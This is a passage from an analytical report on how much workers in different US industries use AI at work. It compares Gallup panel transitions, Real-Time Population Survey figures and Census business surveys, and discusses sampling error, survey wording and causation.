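Such objections affect whether the gaps between industries will close. If retail workers use AI less than finance workers mainly because their employers haven't provided it, the gap should narrow as more stores do so. If many retail workers don't want to use AI, new tools would narrow the gap much less.

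### Where the four fit in Gallup's categories

Walinski and Tanzi both use AI daily. That makes Walinski an exception in retail, where only 10% of workers do. Tanzi is much less unusual in finance, though still in the minority. Gallup's articles don't give the industry's daily use for fall 2025, but 40% of finance workers were frequent users then, and 29% were daily users by August 2026.

The two men would give Gallup the same answer, though they use AI very differently. Over an eight-hour shift, Walinski might ask it eight quick questions, while Tanzi might use it once on a set of documents and save several hours.

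Hatzidakis almost certainly counts as a total user, like 56% of workers in K-12 education. She may also be a frequent user, depending on how often she writes to parents, which O'Brien and Sanders don't report. A teacher who used AI just for recommendation letters might need it only a few weeks a year.

Bingham would probably count as a non-user. If he has asked a chatbot only one question for his work, he would answer "once a year" or less often. He might answer "never" if he asked about Anselm out of personal interest. Religious organizations are not among the ten industries for which Gallup published figures, so it is unclear which figure, if any, would include someone like him.

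### What the interviews can and cannot show

O'Brien and Sanders do not say how they found the four workers. A note at the end of their article covers how Gallup selects its respondents, but not whether the interviewees were among them.

The four are unlikely to be a typical group in any case. Two of them use AI every day, compared with 12% of all employees. If the reporters had picked four employees at random, the chance of getting at least two daily users would have been:

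1 − 0.88⁴ − 4 × 0.12 × 0.88³ ≈ 7%

Reporters usually, and reasonably, look for people with something interesting to say about the subject, so these interviews are a poor basis for estimating how common AI use is. A 70-year-old clerk who consults AI every hour makes a good headline partly because such workers are rare.

The interviews are more useful for understanding what leads people to use AI. Walinski uses it when a customer asks something he can't answer, Tanzi when he has hours of reading to do, and Hatzidakis when she needs to get the tone of a message right. In all three cases the worker has to find, digest or write something. Jobs vary widely in how much of this they involve, even within one company. A Home Depot cashier probably gets far fewer technical questions than Walinski and might have little use for the same assistant.

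The interviews can't show whether the AI's answers were right. Walinski asks about products he doesn't know well, where he is least likely to notice a mistake. Mistakes in an electrical department can be dangerous. For example, a circuit breaker that is too large for its wire can let the wire overheat without cutting the power. A customer who gets a confident wrong answer may leave just as satisfied as one who gets a correct answer, so satisfied customers are weak evidence that the AI is accurate.

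Bingham was probably better able to spot errors, since a pastor is likely to know something about Anselm. But nobody else can judge how bad the answer was without seeing it and knowing which chatbot he used and how he worded his question. One poor answer is also weak evidence of how often chatbots get theology wrong.

Hatzidakis knows what she meant to tell the parents, so she can check most of what matters to her by rereading the message. But the drop in complaints is her own impression, and it could have other causes, such as a different group of students.

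Without AI, Tanzi would need several hours to review the documents. How much of that time he saves depends on how much of the AI's output he checks against the originals, which O'Brien and Sanders don't report. Lisa Kells, a middle school principal in Riverside Unified, told The Riverside Record that she uses the district's AI tools to cross-reference information between documents and then goes back to double-check. If Tanzi does the same, he still spends some of those hours on the review.

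## What repeated interviews show about who takes up AI

The Associated Press interviewed Walinski, Tanzi and the others once, so its report cannot show whether they kept using AI. Gallup's published percentages also don't show how many people started or stopped. Frequent use among all employees rose from 26% in fall 2025 to 28% in February 2026. Only repeated interviews with the same people can show whether, for example, two workers in every hundred became frequent users and none stopped, or twelve started and ten stopped.

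Gallup can interview the same workers repeatedly because its Panel is a standing group. Makridis links the answers of 33,743 workers aged 20 to 65 across six surveys. Gallup ran one survey in 2023, one in 2024, and then one every quarter from spring 2025 to early 2026. About 63% of these workers answered at least twice, which gives 46,067 pairs of consecutive interviews.

| Use at one interview | Frequent use at the next | Occasional use at the next | No use at the next |
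|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 77.3% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| Occasional | 27.9% | 54.6% | 17.5% |
| None | 8.4% | 16.2% | 75.4% |

Occasional users use AI a few times a month or a few times a year. "None" includes people who use it once a year or less.

Occasional use is the least stable of the three categories. By the next interview, 28% of occasional users had become frequent users and 17.5% had stopped using AI, while only 7% of frequent users had stopped. Among workers interviewed at least twice, 43% changed category at some point, and moves from non-use to use outnumbered moves the other way by about 2.5 to 1.

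Some of this movement probably comes from inconsistent answers. Someone who uses AI about once a week might answer "a few times a week" in May and "a few times a month" in August without any change in use. Such errors add moves in both directions, so the difference between upward and downward moves is more reliable than either figure alone. The workers who answered twice are also slightly unrepresentative, since younger and less educated members tend to leave the Panel sooner.

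### New users and deeper use

Makridis concludes that growth since 2024 came mainly from occasional users becoming frequent users, and much less from new users. About one in five occasional users had become frequent users by the 2024 survey and one in three by spring 2025, before the rate fell to around one in four by early 2026. The rates at which non-users took up AI changed little. Between spring 2025 and early 2026, occasional use rose only from 20.2% to 21.3% of workers, while frequent use rose from 19.0% to 27.4%.

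These rates are hard to compare directly because the first two each cover about a year and the later ones cover a quarter. If one in four occasional users moves up within three months, that is faster than one in three within a year, even allowing for some inconsistent answers. Likewise, a steady rate of uptake among non-users from one survey to the next, after the surveys became quarterly, suggests that uptake sped up.

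Non-users also supplied many of the new frequent users. Each was unlikely to make that jump, but there were a lot of them. Moves out of non-use made up 13.5% of all pairs of interviews, and 24.6% of non-users made such a move, so about 55% of pairs must have started with a non-user. A similar calculation from the 5.5% of pairs in which a user stopped implies that about 22% started with an occasional user. For every 100 pairs, the moves into frequent use were therefore roughly:

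- from occasional use: 22 × 0.279 ≈ 6.1
- from non-use: 55 × 0.084 ≈ 4.6

More than 40% of the people who became frequent users had been non-users at the previous interview. From spring 2025 to early 2026, the share of workers who didn't use AI fell from 60.8% to 51.3%, slightly more than the share of frequent users rose. The number of occasional users stayed about the same because new users replaced those who became frequent users. Makridis is right that use deepened, but the paper understates how much new users contributed.

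If the rates in the table applied indefinitely, use would level off with about 43% of workers as frequent users, 26% as occasional users and 31% as non-users. This is a poor forecast, because the rates have already changed and the table mixes yearly and quarterly intervals. But it does show how growth could end well short of 100%, once as many people stop using AI as start.

### Industries in early 2026

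Makridis doesn't break the transition rates down by industry, so retail's low use could mean that few of its workers ever try AI, or that many try it and give up. The paper does report each industry's AI use in early 2026, and the change in frequent use from the average of the spring and summer 2025 surveys to the average of the next two.

| Industry | Frequent users, early 2026 | Change in frequent use |
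|---|---|---|
| Technology | About 60% | Up 9 to 10 points |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 43% to 47% | Up 9 to 10 points |
| Consulting | 43% to 47% | Up 5 to 7 points |
| Education | Near 30% | Up 5 to 7 points |
| Health care | High 20s | Up 7 to 8 points |
| Retail and sales | 20% to 21% | Up, size not stated |
| Manufacturing and extraction | 20% to 21% | Up, size not stated |
| Hospitality, travel and food | About 15% | Close to zero |

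In Makridis's chart, retail ranks above both hospitality and transportation, which are not among the ten industries Gallup published. But the order at the bottom is uncertain. The paper includes industries with at least 300 respondents per survey. If retail and hospitality had 300 each, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about six points, slightly more than the difference itself.

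Changes calculated from averages of two surveys are less noisy than the quarterly changes in Gallup's articles. Both show AI use in technology and finance moving further ahead of use in hospitality. In technology, occasional use fell by about five points as frequent use rose, as would be expected if many occasional users became frequent users.

Health care had nearly as many frequent users as education but far fewer occasional ones, at about 17% of its workers. A little over 60% of its users therefore used AI every week, a larger proportion than in education and about the same as in finance and consulting. State and local government had the largest share of occasional users of any sector, in the mid-to-high 20s. If they become frequent users at the rate other workers have, frequent use there could grow quickly.

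### Jobs that could be done remotely

Much of the gap between industries could come from the kinds of job they offer. Gallup classes a role as "remote-capable" if the employee says it could reasonably be done remotely, wherever they actually work. Most of these roles are desk jobs. In fall 2025, Kemp reported, 66% of employees in remote-capable roles were total users, compared with 32% in other roles. That difference had grown from 13 points in 2023 to 34.

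Suppose that job type were all that mattered, so that remote-capable workers used AI equally in every industry, and so did everyone else. If r is the share of an industry's jobs that are remote-capable, its total use would be:

66r + 32(1 − r) = 32 + 34r

If job type alone explained AI use, every industry's rate would fall between 32%, the rate in roles that aren't remote-capable, and 66%, the rate in roles that are. Retail's 33% would mean that 3% of its jobs are remote-capable, and technology's 77% would mean an impossible 132%. The same calculation works for frequent use (40% in remote-capable roles and 17% in others) and daily use (19% and 7%). All three measures would then give the same remote-capable share for a given industry.

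| Industry | Implied by total use | Implied by frequent use | Implied by daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 132% | 174% | 200% |
| Finance | 94% | 100% | – |
| Colleges and universities | 91% | – | – |
| Professional services | 88% | 83% | 75% |
| K-12 education | 71% | – | – |
| Government or public policy | 29% | – | – |
| Health care | 26% | 35% | 50% |
| Retail | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| All employees | 41% | 39% | 42% |

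For retail, a shortage of desk jobs may be nearly the whole explanation. The 3% is close to the share of Home Depot's employees based at its headquarters, just under 4%. But the 3% is only a rough estimate, because with 500 retail respondents, sampling error alone would allow anything from zero to about 15%. Sampling error might also account for the higher figures implied by frequent and daily use.

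Remote-capable jobs explain only part of the high AI use in technology. Even if every technology worker had such a job, the formula would give 66%, which is 11 points too low and well outside any likely sampling error. The true gap is larger, because the 66% average includes technology workers, who pull it up. Programmers' use of coding assistants is one likely reason for the gap.

The figures for two other industries look odd. Teachers probably use AI more than others whose work keeps them on site, because if 71% of jobs in K-12 schools were remote-capable, most teachers would have to think they could teach their classes from home. Government's 29% seems low for an industry with so much office work, so its desk workers may use AI less than desk workers elsewhere.

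The formula also limits how much of the gap in AI use between technology and retail can be explained by job type. It gives the largest gap when one industry has only remote-capable jobs and the other has none.

| Measure | Actual gap | Largest gap from job type | Share of actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | 44 points | 34 points | 77% |
| Frequent use | 38 points | 23 points | 61% |
| Daily use | 21 points | 12 points | 57% |

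Job type can explain at most about three-quarters of the gap in total use, and less of the gap in daily use. Its actual contribution is smaller because neither industry is at the extreme.

AI use varies widely among desk jobs. In early 2026, about 44% of workers in business and financial occupations used AI frequently, while the share in office and administrative occupations was in the low 20s, about the same as in retail. The tasks people do seem to matter more than whether they work at a desk, and exposure scores, which predict how much of a job AI could do, measure those tasks more directly.

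*AI at Work* (2026), a survey that the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative ran with Ipsos, found a similar divide. Among white-collar workers, 54% used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

### Rank and income

Leaders use AI more than the people who work for them. The table combines Kemp's fall 2025 figures with a spring 2026 update from Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. It also includes figures for workplaces that make AI tools available, from the February 2026 survey and Kemp's *AI in the Workplace*.

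| Rank | Total users, fall 2025 | Frequent users, 2023 | Frequent users, fall 2025 | Frequent users, spring 2026 | Frequent users where tools are available, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 69% | 17% | 44% | 51% | 67% |
| Managers | 55% | 15% | 30% | 36% | 52% |
| Individual contributors | 40% | 9% | 23% | 26% | 46% |

The gap in frequent AI use between leaders and individual contributors (employees responsible only for their own work) grew from 8 percentage points in 2023 to 25 in spring 2026.

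Differences in rank alone can't explain the highest and lowest figures in the industry table. An industry made up entirely of leaders would have 69% total use, eight points below technology. One with no leaders or managers would have 40%, seven points above retail. Rank also overlaps with job type because, as Kemp points out, leaders are more likely to have office-based jobs.

Better access to tools doesn't seem to explain the gap, although leaders may also have that advantage. Where tools were available, leaders were ahead of individual contributors by 21 percentage points in frequent use, the same as among all employees a few months earlier. Providing tools to everyone might therefore raise use at every rank without narrowing the gap. But workplaces that already provide tools probably have more desk jobs than the rest, so the same may not be true of a retail chain.

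Use also rises with household income, though only in the upper half of the range. Makridis finds that in early 2026, frequent use was about 19% in households earning less than $48,000 and about 20% in those earning $48,000 to $89,900. It was 26% and 33% in the next two income groups, and nearly 46% in households earning $180,000 or more. In 2023, it was between 8% and 11% in most income groups. Occasional use differs much less by income, so the groups have diverged mainly in how regularly they use AI.

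Frequent use in retail is close to that of the two lower income groups, while technology's 60% is well above that of the highest. Income probably reflects the kind of job someone has more than it drives AI use. A programmer is paid well to write code and uses AI to write it, and would presumably keep using AI after a pay cut. Household income also includes a partner's earnings, so it is an imprecise measure of the worker's own job.

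### Employers' support

In the working paper, the strongest predictor of frequent use is whether employees think their organization has communicated a clear plan for AI. Those who say it has are 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than those who don't, with a 95% margin of error of a little over two points. In the same model, having a college degree adds nine points, working full time adds about six, and being 30 years older subtracts about six.

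The 27-point figure is adjusted for education, age, sex, race, family circumstances, full-time work and remote work, but not for industry or occupation. The omission matters because technology companies probably communicate more plans for AI and also employ more people who would use it anyway.

In a made-up example, two industries have 100 workers each, and having a plan has no effect on AI use. In the first industry, 50 workers report a clear plan, and 60% of workers use AI frequently, both among those with a plan and those without. In the second, 15 report a plan, and 20% of each group use AI frequently. When the industries are combined, 33 of the 65 workers with a plan are frequent users (51%), compared with 47 of the 135 without one (35%). This 16-point gap comes entirely from differences between the industries.

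Even if clear plans caused the full 27 points, they would explain only part of the differences between industries. If, for example, half of technology workers and 15% of retail workers reported a plan, that 35-point difference, multiplied by 0.27, would account for about nine points of the 38-point gap in frequent use in fall 2025.

Kemp reports similar comparisons among employees whose organizations provide AI tools.

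| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Frequent users among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes they use | 88% | 55% |
| Their manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% |
| Their organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| Their organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

The first comparison is partly circular, since someone who has barely used AI would find it hard to strongly agree that it fits well with their work. The other comparisons have a milder version of this problem, because a worker who uses AI every day has more occasions to hear a manager's views on it or to look up the policy.

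Employees don't always know what their organization is doing, either. In August 2025, 26% of individual contributors didn't know whether their organization had adopted AI, compared with 7% of leaders, according to Kemp. On-site, part-time and front-line workers were also less likely to know. A store clerk may therefore report "no clear plan" when the company has one but has explained it only to its office staff.

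Makridis finds other signs that the answers depend on the worker as well as the employer. College graduates are about ten points more likely to report a clear plan, as are workers who have recently received meaningful feedback. Makridis suggests that employees judge whether a plan exists largely from how their managers communicate day to day.

### Why some workers don't use AI when they can

Kemp's article on the February 2026 survey also lists why some employees rarely or never use AI even though their organization makes it available. Respondents could give more than one reason.

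| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| They prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| They are ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| They don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Habit is the most common reason in this table among non-users, but habit and privacy worries are also common among people who use AI now and then. The two groups differ more on ethics (by 18 points) and usefulness (by 17). Kemp infers that these two concerns are the main barriers to starting. That is plausible, though some people may have decided AI was useless or unethical only after choosing not to use it.

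In January, Kemp described lack of usefulness as the most common barrier to individual use, but in the February table it is the least common of the four barriers among non-users. The February figures cover only workplaces where AI is available, and employers have presumably been quicker to provide it where it seemed useful. Workers at other workplaces, probably including many in retail, may be more likely to say that AI can't help with their jobs.

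Among individual contributors whose employers provide AI tools, 54% aren't frequent users, so putting more tools in stores may not be enough for retail to catch up.

Fear of losing one's job doesn't seem to keep people away from AI. Makridis finds that workers who think technology is likely to eliminate their job within five years are 9 to 15 points more likely to be frequent users. Using AI may make people more aware of what it can do, or workers in threatened jobs may be trying to keep up.

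### Testing for cause and effect

Repeated interviews could provide a better test of whether employers' plans lead people to use AI. Researchers could compare workers who reported no plan at one interview and a clear plan at the next with workers in the same industry and occupation who still reported no plan, and check whether the first group's AI use rose more. Because this test would measure changes in each worker's use, it would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as ambition or an interest in technology.

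Makridis compares the same employees' engagement, burnout and job satisfaction across repeated interviews. The 27-point figure for frequent use, however, comes from comparing different people.

The engagement results suggest caution about the 27-point difference in AI use linked to plans. When Makridis compares different workers, frequent AI use goes with higher engagement mainly where there is a clear plan, which adds 0.213 standard deviations to the association. When each worker is compared with their own earlier answers, the addition falls by 70%, to 0.064, and for burnout and satisfaction it is no longer distinguishable from zero. The drop shows how much of an association can come from differences between the people being compared. If the 27-point difference shrank by as much, it would be about eight points, but nobody knows whether it would.

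Makridis also looks at people who changed jobs, since a new employer brings a new approach to AI. Among them, frequent use without a clear plan is associated with more burnout, and a clear plan appears to offset most of it. But the estimated offset is −0.234 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.150, so its 95% confidence interval, about −0.53 to 0.06, includes zero. Gallup doesn't record who people work for, so Makridis infers job changes from drops in how long people say they have been with their employer. Someone who likes AI might also choose a company that encourages it. Makridis acknowledges that none of this is a randomized experiment.

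National trends give little support to the idea that clear plans drove the latest growth in frequent use. Makridis's April paper put the share of employees reporting a clear plan at 26%, and Gallup found the same share in August, while frequent use rose from 28% in February to 32% in August. On its tracking page, Gallup calls manager support the "strongest driver" of widespread adoption, but its comparisons can't establish that manager support causes adoption.

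A second study with repeated interviews suggests that AI users and non-users differ to begin with. Gallup and its partners surveyed more than 17,000 workers for *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), and over 11,000 of them took part in both years. Of employees who use AI at least weekly, 52% have "quality jobs", compared with 32% of those who never use it. The definition covers pay, safety, schedules, chances to grow and a say in decisions. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, describes AI users as more likely to hold such jobs already. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that the benefits have gone mostly to people likely to be in upper-level positions. If good employers both treat their staff well and provide AI, then AI use, trust in leadership and clear communication will be correlated even if none of them causes the others.

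Makridis works for Gallup and holds positions at Arizona State University, the University of Nicosia and Stanford. The paper states that its views are his own. Gallup owns the data and sells companies advice on managing employees, so a finding that managers and clear communication are the key to AI adoption suits its business. That is little reason to doubt the transition table, which mostly involves counting answers, but more reason to want researchers without ties to Gallup to test the 27-point figure, this time accounting for industry and occupation.

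## How other national surveys rank the industries

Independent surveys that asked American workers and employers similar questions rank the industries in much the same order as Gallup's, but the levels of AI use they report differ much more. In retail, 32% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs, while about 14% of firms said in spring 2026 that they used AI at all.

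### Workers in the Real-Time Population Survey

The survey most like Gallup's is the Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use to track generative AI. It has run online since 2020. Its first questions on generative AI date from August 2024, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), and it now also includes questions about particular tasks.

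Each quarter, 5,000 to 6,000 people aged 18 to 64 answer the AI questions. They read a definition of generative AI that includes ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples, and those with a job then answer the question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Unlike Gallup's question, this one covers only generative AI and sets no minimum frequency. The respondents come from a commercial online panel, while Gallup recruits its panel randomly.

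*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares this survey with two surveys of employers and is the source of most of the November 2025 figures below. The rest of the November figures and the later ones come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming).

| Industry | Gallup, fall 2025 | Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Real-Time Population Survey, latest |
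|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (Gallup) or information | 77% | 70% | 68% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Finance | 64% | 63% | – |
| Professional services | 62% | 62% | 70% (second quarter) |
| Real estate | – | 58% | – |
| Wholesale trade | – | 48% | – |
| Construction | – | 43% | 44% (second quarter) |
| Manufacturing | 41% | 40% | 48% (second quarter) |
| Retail | 33% | 32% | 34% (first quarter) |
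| Hotels and restaurants | – | 21% | – |
| All workers | 46% | 41% | – |

In the four industries that both surveys cover under the same name, the figures are within about a point of each other. This is closer than expected, since sampling error alone would typically put the finance figures two or three points apart if 300 of the online survey's respondents and 500 of Gallup's worked in finance. Some differences in method may also cancel out, since asking only about generative AI lowers the online survey's figures, while counting very rare users raises them. The online survey's national figure is five points lower than Gallup's, so the two surveys probably differ more in other industries.

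Information differs from Gallup's technology industry in that it includes publishers, broadcasters and phone companies as well as software makers, while computer services firms fall under professional services. This probably makes information look lower, and professional services higher, than they would under Gallup's labels. Classification may also affect health care, which is behind finance and professional services in Allen's charts, as in Gallup's results. Allen points out that drug companies count as manufacturers and life sciences research firms as professional services, and both are likely to be heavy users of AI.

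Hotels and restaurants are 11 points below retail here, and they were also below it in Makridis's figures. With 300 respondents in each industry, the margin of error on that difference would be about seven points, so retail is very unlikely to be the lowest-ranked industry.

Between November 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, AI use rose by about eight percentage points in both professional services and manufacturing. Retail had gained only one point by the first quarter of 2026, reaching 33.6%, slightly below the 34.8% that Bick and colleagues found when they first asked in August 2024. Gallup also found no change in retail's total use between August and fall 2025, so two separate surveys suggest that retail has largely missed the growth in other industries.

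The survey also measures the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, put that share at 8.4% for finance workers in late 2025 and 9.7% in the second quarter of 2026. The average for all workers had reached 6.3% by then, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The quarterly figures for a single industry vary widely. Construction went from 42.8% to 51.4% and back to 43.5% in three successive quarters of Bick and colleagues' series. Manufacturing fell from 35.2% to 25.0% between August and November 2024, and retail and information fell by seven and eight points over the same period. So many workers in three industries probably did not stop using AI that fall.

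This matters for Allen's finding that manufacturing had the strongest growth of five large industries, 14.5 points in the year to November 2025. That year begins with the lowest figure in the series. From August 2024 to November 2025, manufacturing gained less than five points.

### A second survey of workers

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues ran another national survey for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), with about 25,100 respondents across six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They repeated several of Bick and colleagues' questions word for word, but drew their sample from a different company's panel and included people over 65.

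Other national survey research found the highest AI use in information services, management (presumably company head offices), real estate, construction and education, and much lower use in agriculture, mining and government. Education also ranked high in Gallup's survey. Government seems to rank lower than it did in Gallup's survey, where it was about level with manufacturing and health care.

Construction's place near the top is hard to believe when so many of its workers are on building sites. The Real-Time Population Survey also ranks it above manufacturing and retail. But both surveys rely on commercial online panels, and the construction workers who join them may well spend more time at a desk than most in their industry. Gallup's Panel would be a useful check, but Gallup doesn't publish a figure for construction.

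The surveys of workers also disagree on the national trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, last updated in November 2026, shows AI use at work still rising toward 50% in Gallup's survey and the Real-Time Population Survey, but falling in Hartley and colleagues' latest results.

### Businesses in the Census Bureau's survey

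In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The Bureau divides its sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups of 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so it contacts each business every 12 weeks. Allen counts about 20,000 responses to each round in late 2025, or about 10% of the businesses contacted.

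The next table compares firms' answers with workers' answers. Most of the firm figures are Allen's averages for the end of 2025. The construction and manufacturing figures come from *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), which reports on extra AI questions the U.S. Census Bureau asked that winter. The retail figure is from May 2026 and appears in the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*.

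| Industry | Workers who use generative AI, November 2025 | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 70% | 37% |
| Finance | 63% | 30% |
| Professional services | 62% | 33% |
| Real estate | 58% | 24% |
| Wholesale trade | 48% | 13% |
| Construction | 43% | Under 10% |
| Manufacturing | 40% | 12% |
| Retail | 32% | About 14% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 21% | 8% |
| All | 41% | 18% |

The two columns are in nearly the same order, and information, finance, professional services and real estate are the top four in both. The rank correlation is about 0.8 to 0.9, depending on where construction and retail belong, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

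The order is less certain lower down. Retail is slightly above manufacturing among firms but eight points below it among workers. Construction is near the bottom among firms, which adds to the doubt about its high figures in the online panels. Education again ranks high, as Garcia Luna places firms in educational services just behind those in information and professional services. Since the survey covers businesses, these are presumably organizations such as private schools and tutoring companies.

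More recent figures show growth across the economy. By May 2026, 39.7% of information firms and 33.9% of finance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of all firms using AI at 24.6% for the two weeks ending October 4, 2026.

In the same two weeks, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three points more than businesses in general. Among workers, Gallup found health care five points below the national figure. These results can both be true because one is a share of businesses and the other is a share of workers. A dental practice counts as an AI user if the dentist dictates notes to an AI tool, even if nobody else there uses it. Much of the industry's workforce is in hospitals and nursing homes, where one such user makes little difference to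 the share of workers.

The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. In May, about 17% of retail firms expected to, compared with roughly 39% in finance, which would widen the gap from 20 percentage points to 22. Such forecasts have recently been accurate. In a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

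### Counting firms or counting workers

The Census Bureau's main figures count each firm once, whatever its size, so Home Depot has the same weight as a hardware store with three employees. An employment-weighted figure counts each firm in proportion to its workers, so it gives the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Neither figure gives the share of workers who use AI themselves.

Suppose two industries each have 1,000 workers, with 910 at one large firm and 10 at each of nine small firms. In industry A, only the large firm uses AI, and 400 of its workers use it themselves. In industry B, the only firms that use AI are six of the small ones, where every worker uses it.

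| Measure | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 1 of 10 = 10% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI (employment-weighted) | 910 of 1,000 = 91% | 60 of 1,000 = 6% |
| Workers who use AI | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 60 of 1,000 = 6% |

Industry B is far ahead if we count firms but far behind if we count workers, so weighting could reverse the order of real industries as well as change their measured levels of AI use.

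In practice it seems not to do so at the top, because large firms in high-use industries also use AI a lot. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyze answers to the Census Bureau's extra questions from the winter and find that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. Weighted by employment, the share was 60% to 70%.

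Across the economy, Bonney and colleagues put the share of firms using AI at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The weighted share is higher because firms with at least 250 employees use AI more than small ones and have 56% of the workers, though they are 0.9% of all firms. By October 2026, the 12-week average share of these large firms using AI was 40.7%, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

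Another employer survey gives a much higher figure. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked business executives about AI in its monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty. The 1,032 respondents reported whether their firms used any of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, image processing and text generation. The survey found that 78% of workers were at firms that used at least one of the seven, and 54% were at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

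Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the biggest reason these surveys disagree. Bonney and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The Atlanta figure of 78% is 60 points above the Census Bureau's 18%. Weighting the Census figure by employment closes only 14 of those points, so weighting accounts for less than a quarter of the gap. Counting each firm in the Atlanta sample equally still gives 69%, although large firms make up a far larger share of that sample than of the economy.

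Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions and from who chooses to answer them. The Atlanta survey would count a factory with a robot arm as an AI user, even if its owner would never report it as one to the Census Bureau. But this broader definition can't be the whole explanation either, because the 54% for language models alone is still well above 32%. Executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may run more modern firms or, as Allen suggests, feel some pressure to report that they use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, also surveyed executives, nearly 6,000 of them in four countries, and again found that 69% of firms used AI.

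### How wording moves an industry

Until November 17, 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", a phrase meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. From that date it asked about AI use in any business function.

The change raised the figures in every industry Allen examines, but by very different amounts. The figure for manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, and the figure for professional services by 10.6 points, or 47%. These increases imply the following levels.

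| Industry | Old question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Gap | 17.8 points | 20.9 points |
| Ratio | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Growth in use between the two sets of surveys can explain only a little of this difference. The national rate had risen by 3.9 points over the previous year, and at that pace two or three more months would have added about one point.

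The difference is probably because professional firms sell office work. A consultant who drafts a report with AI is using it to produce a service, which counted under both questions. A manufacturer whose marketing department used AI every day, but not to produce goods, would count only under the new one. Professional services ranked first under both questions, but their rate of AI use was nearly five times manufacturing's under the old question and less than three times under the new one. Most of the rise in manufacturing's figures between early and late 2025 came from the change in the question.

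Wording also affects how many workers count as AI users. None of the four additional surveys in the next table has published results by industry, but they show how much the national estimate can vary. Their results appear in Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*; the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*; Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026), on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York; and the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), on a survey of households.

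| Survey | What counts as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, September 2025 | At least some of one's work is done with AI | 21% |
| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | Generative AI in the past month, leaving out AI answers in search engines | 25% |
| New York Fed, November 2025 | AI tools in the current job in the past 12 months | 39% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Generative AI for one's job | 41% |
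| Gallup, fall 2025 | AI at least a few times a year | 46% |
| Census household survey, March 2026 | AI for at least one of 11 listed tasks | 55% |

A list of tasks probably reminds people of things they would otherwise forget, such as asking a chatbot for technical help. But 30% of the Census Bureau's AI users had not used it at all in the previous week, and only 24% had used it every day. As shares of all workers, that gives:

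- used AI in the past week: 0.70 × 55% ≈ 39%
- used AI every day: 0.24 × 55% ≈ 13%

Gallup's figure for daily use was also 13% in February 2026. In November 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey found that 12% of workers had used generative AI daily in the previous week and 35% at least once. These three surveys give similar figures for regular users and differ mainly in how many occasional users they count. A broader question would raise the figures most for industries such as state and local government, where Makridis found the largest share of occasional users, so daily use is the safer measure for comparing industries across surveys.

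The Federal Reserve's 25% doesn't fit this pattern. Its question follows Bick and colleagues' and covers a month, yet the result is ten percentage points below their figure for one week. Leaving out AI answers in search engines may explain part of the difference, and the choice of panel may explain some of the rest.

### What employers know

The person who fills in a survey for a company of 5,000 people may not know whether its staff use AI, whereas a worker knows about their own use. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of the Census Bureau's respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Others may have answered "no" without knowing whether their staff used it.

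Many workers seem to have used AI without their employers' knowledge. Bonney and colleagues report that, in a Census survey, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which employed 41% of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week. If employers knew about all of this use, about 86% of workers at the firms that reported AI use would have to use it every week. That share is implausibly high, even allowing for the Census survey's exclusion of government employees.

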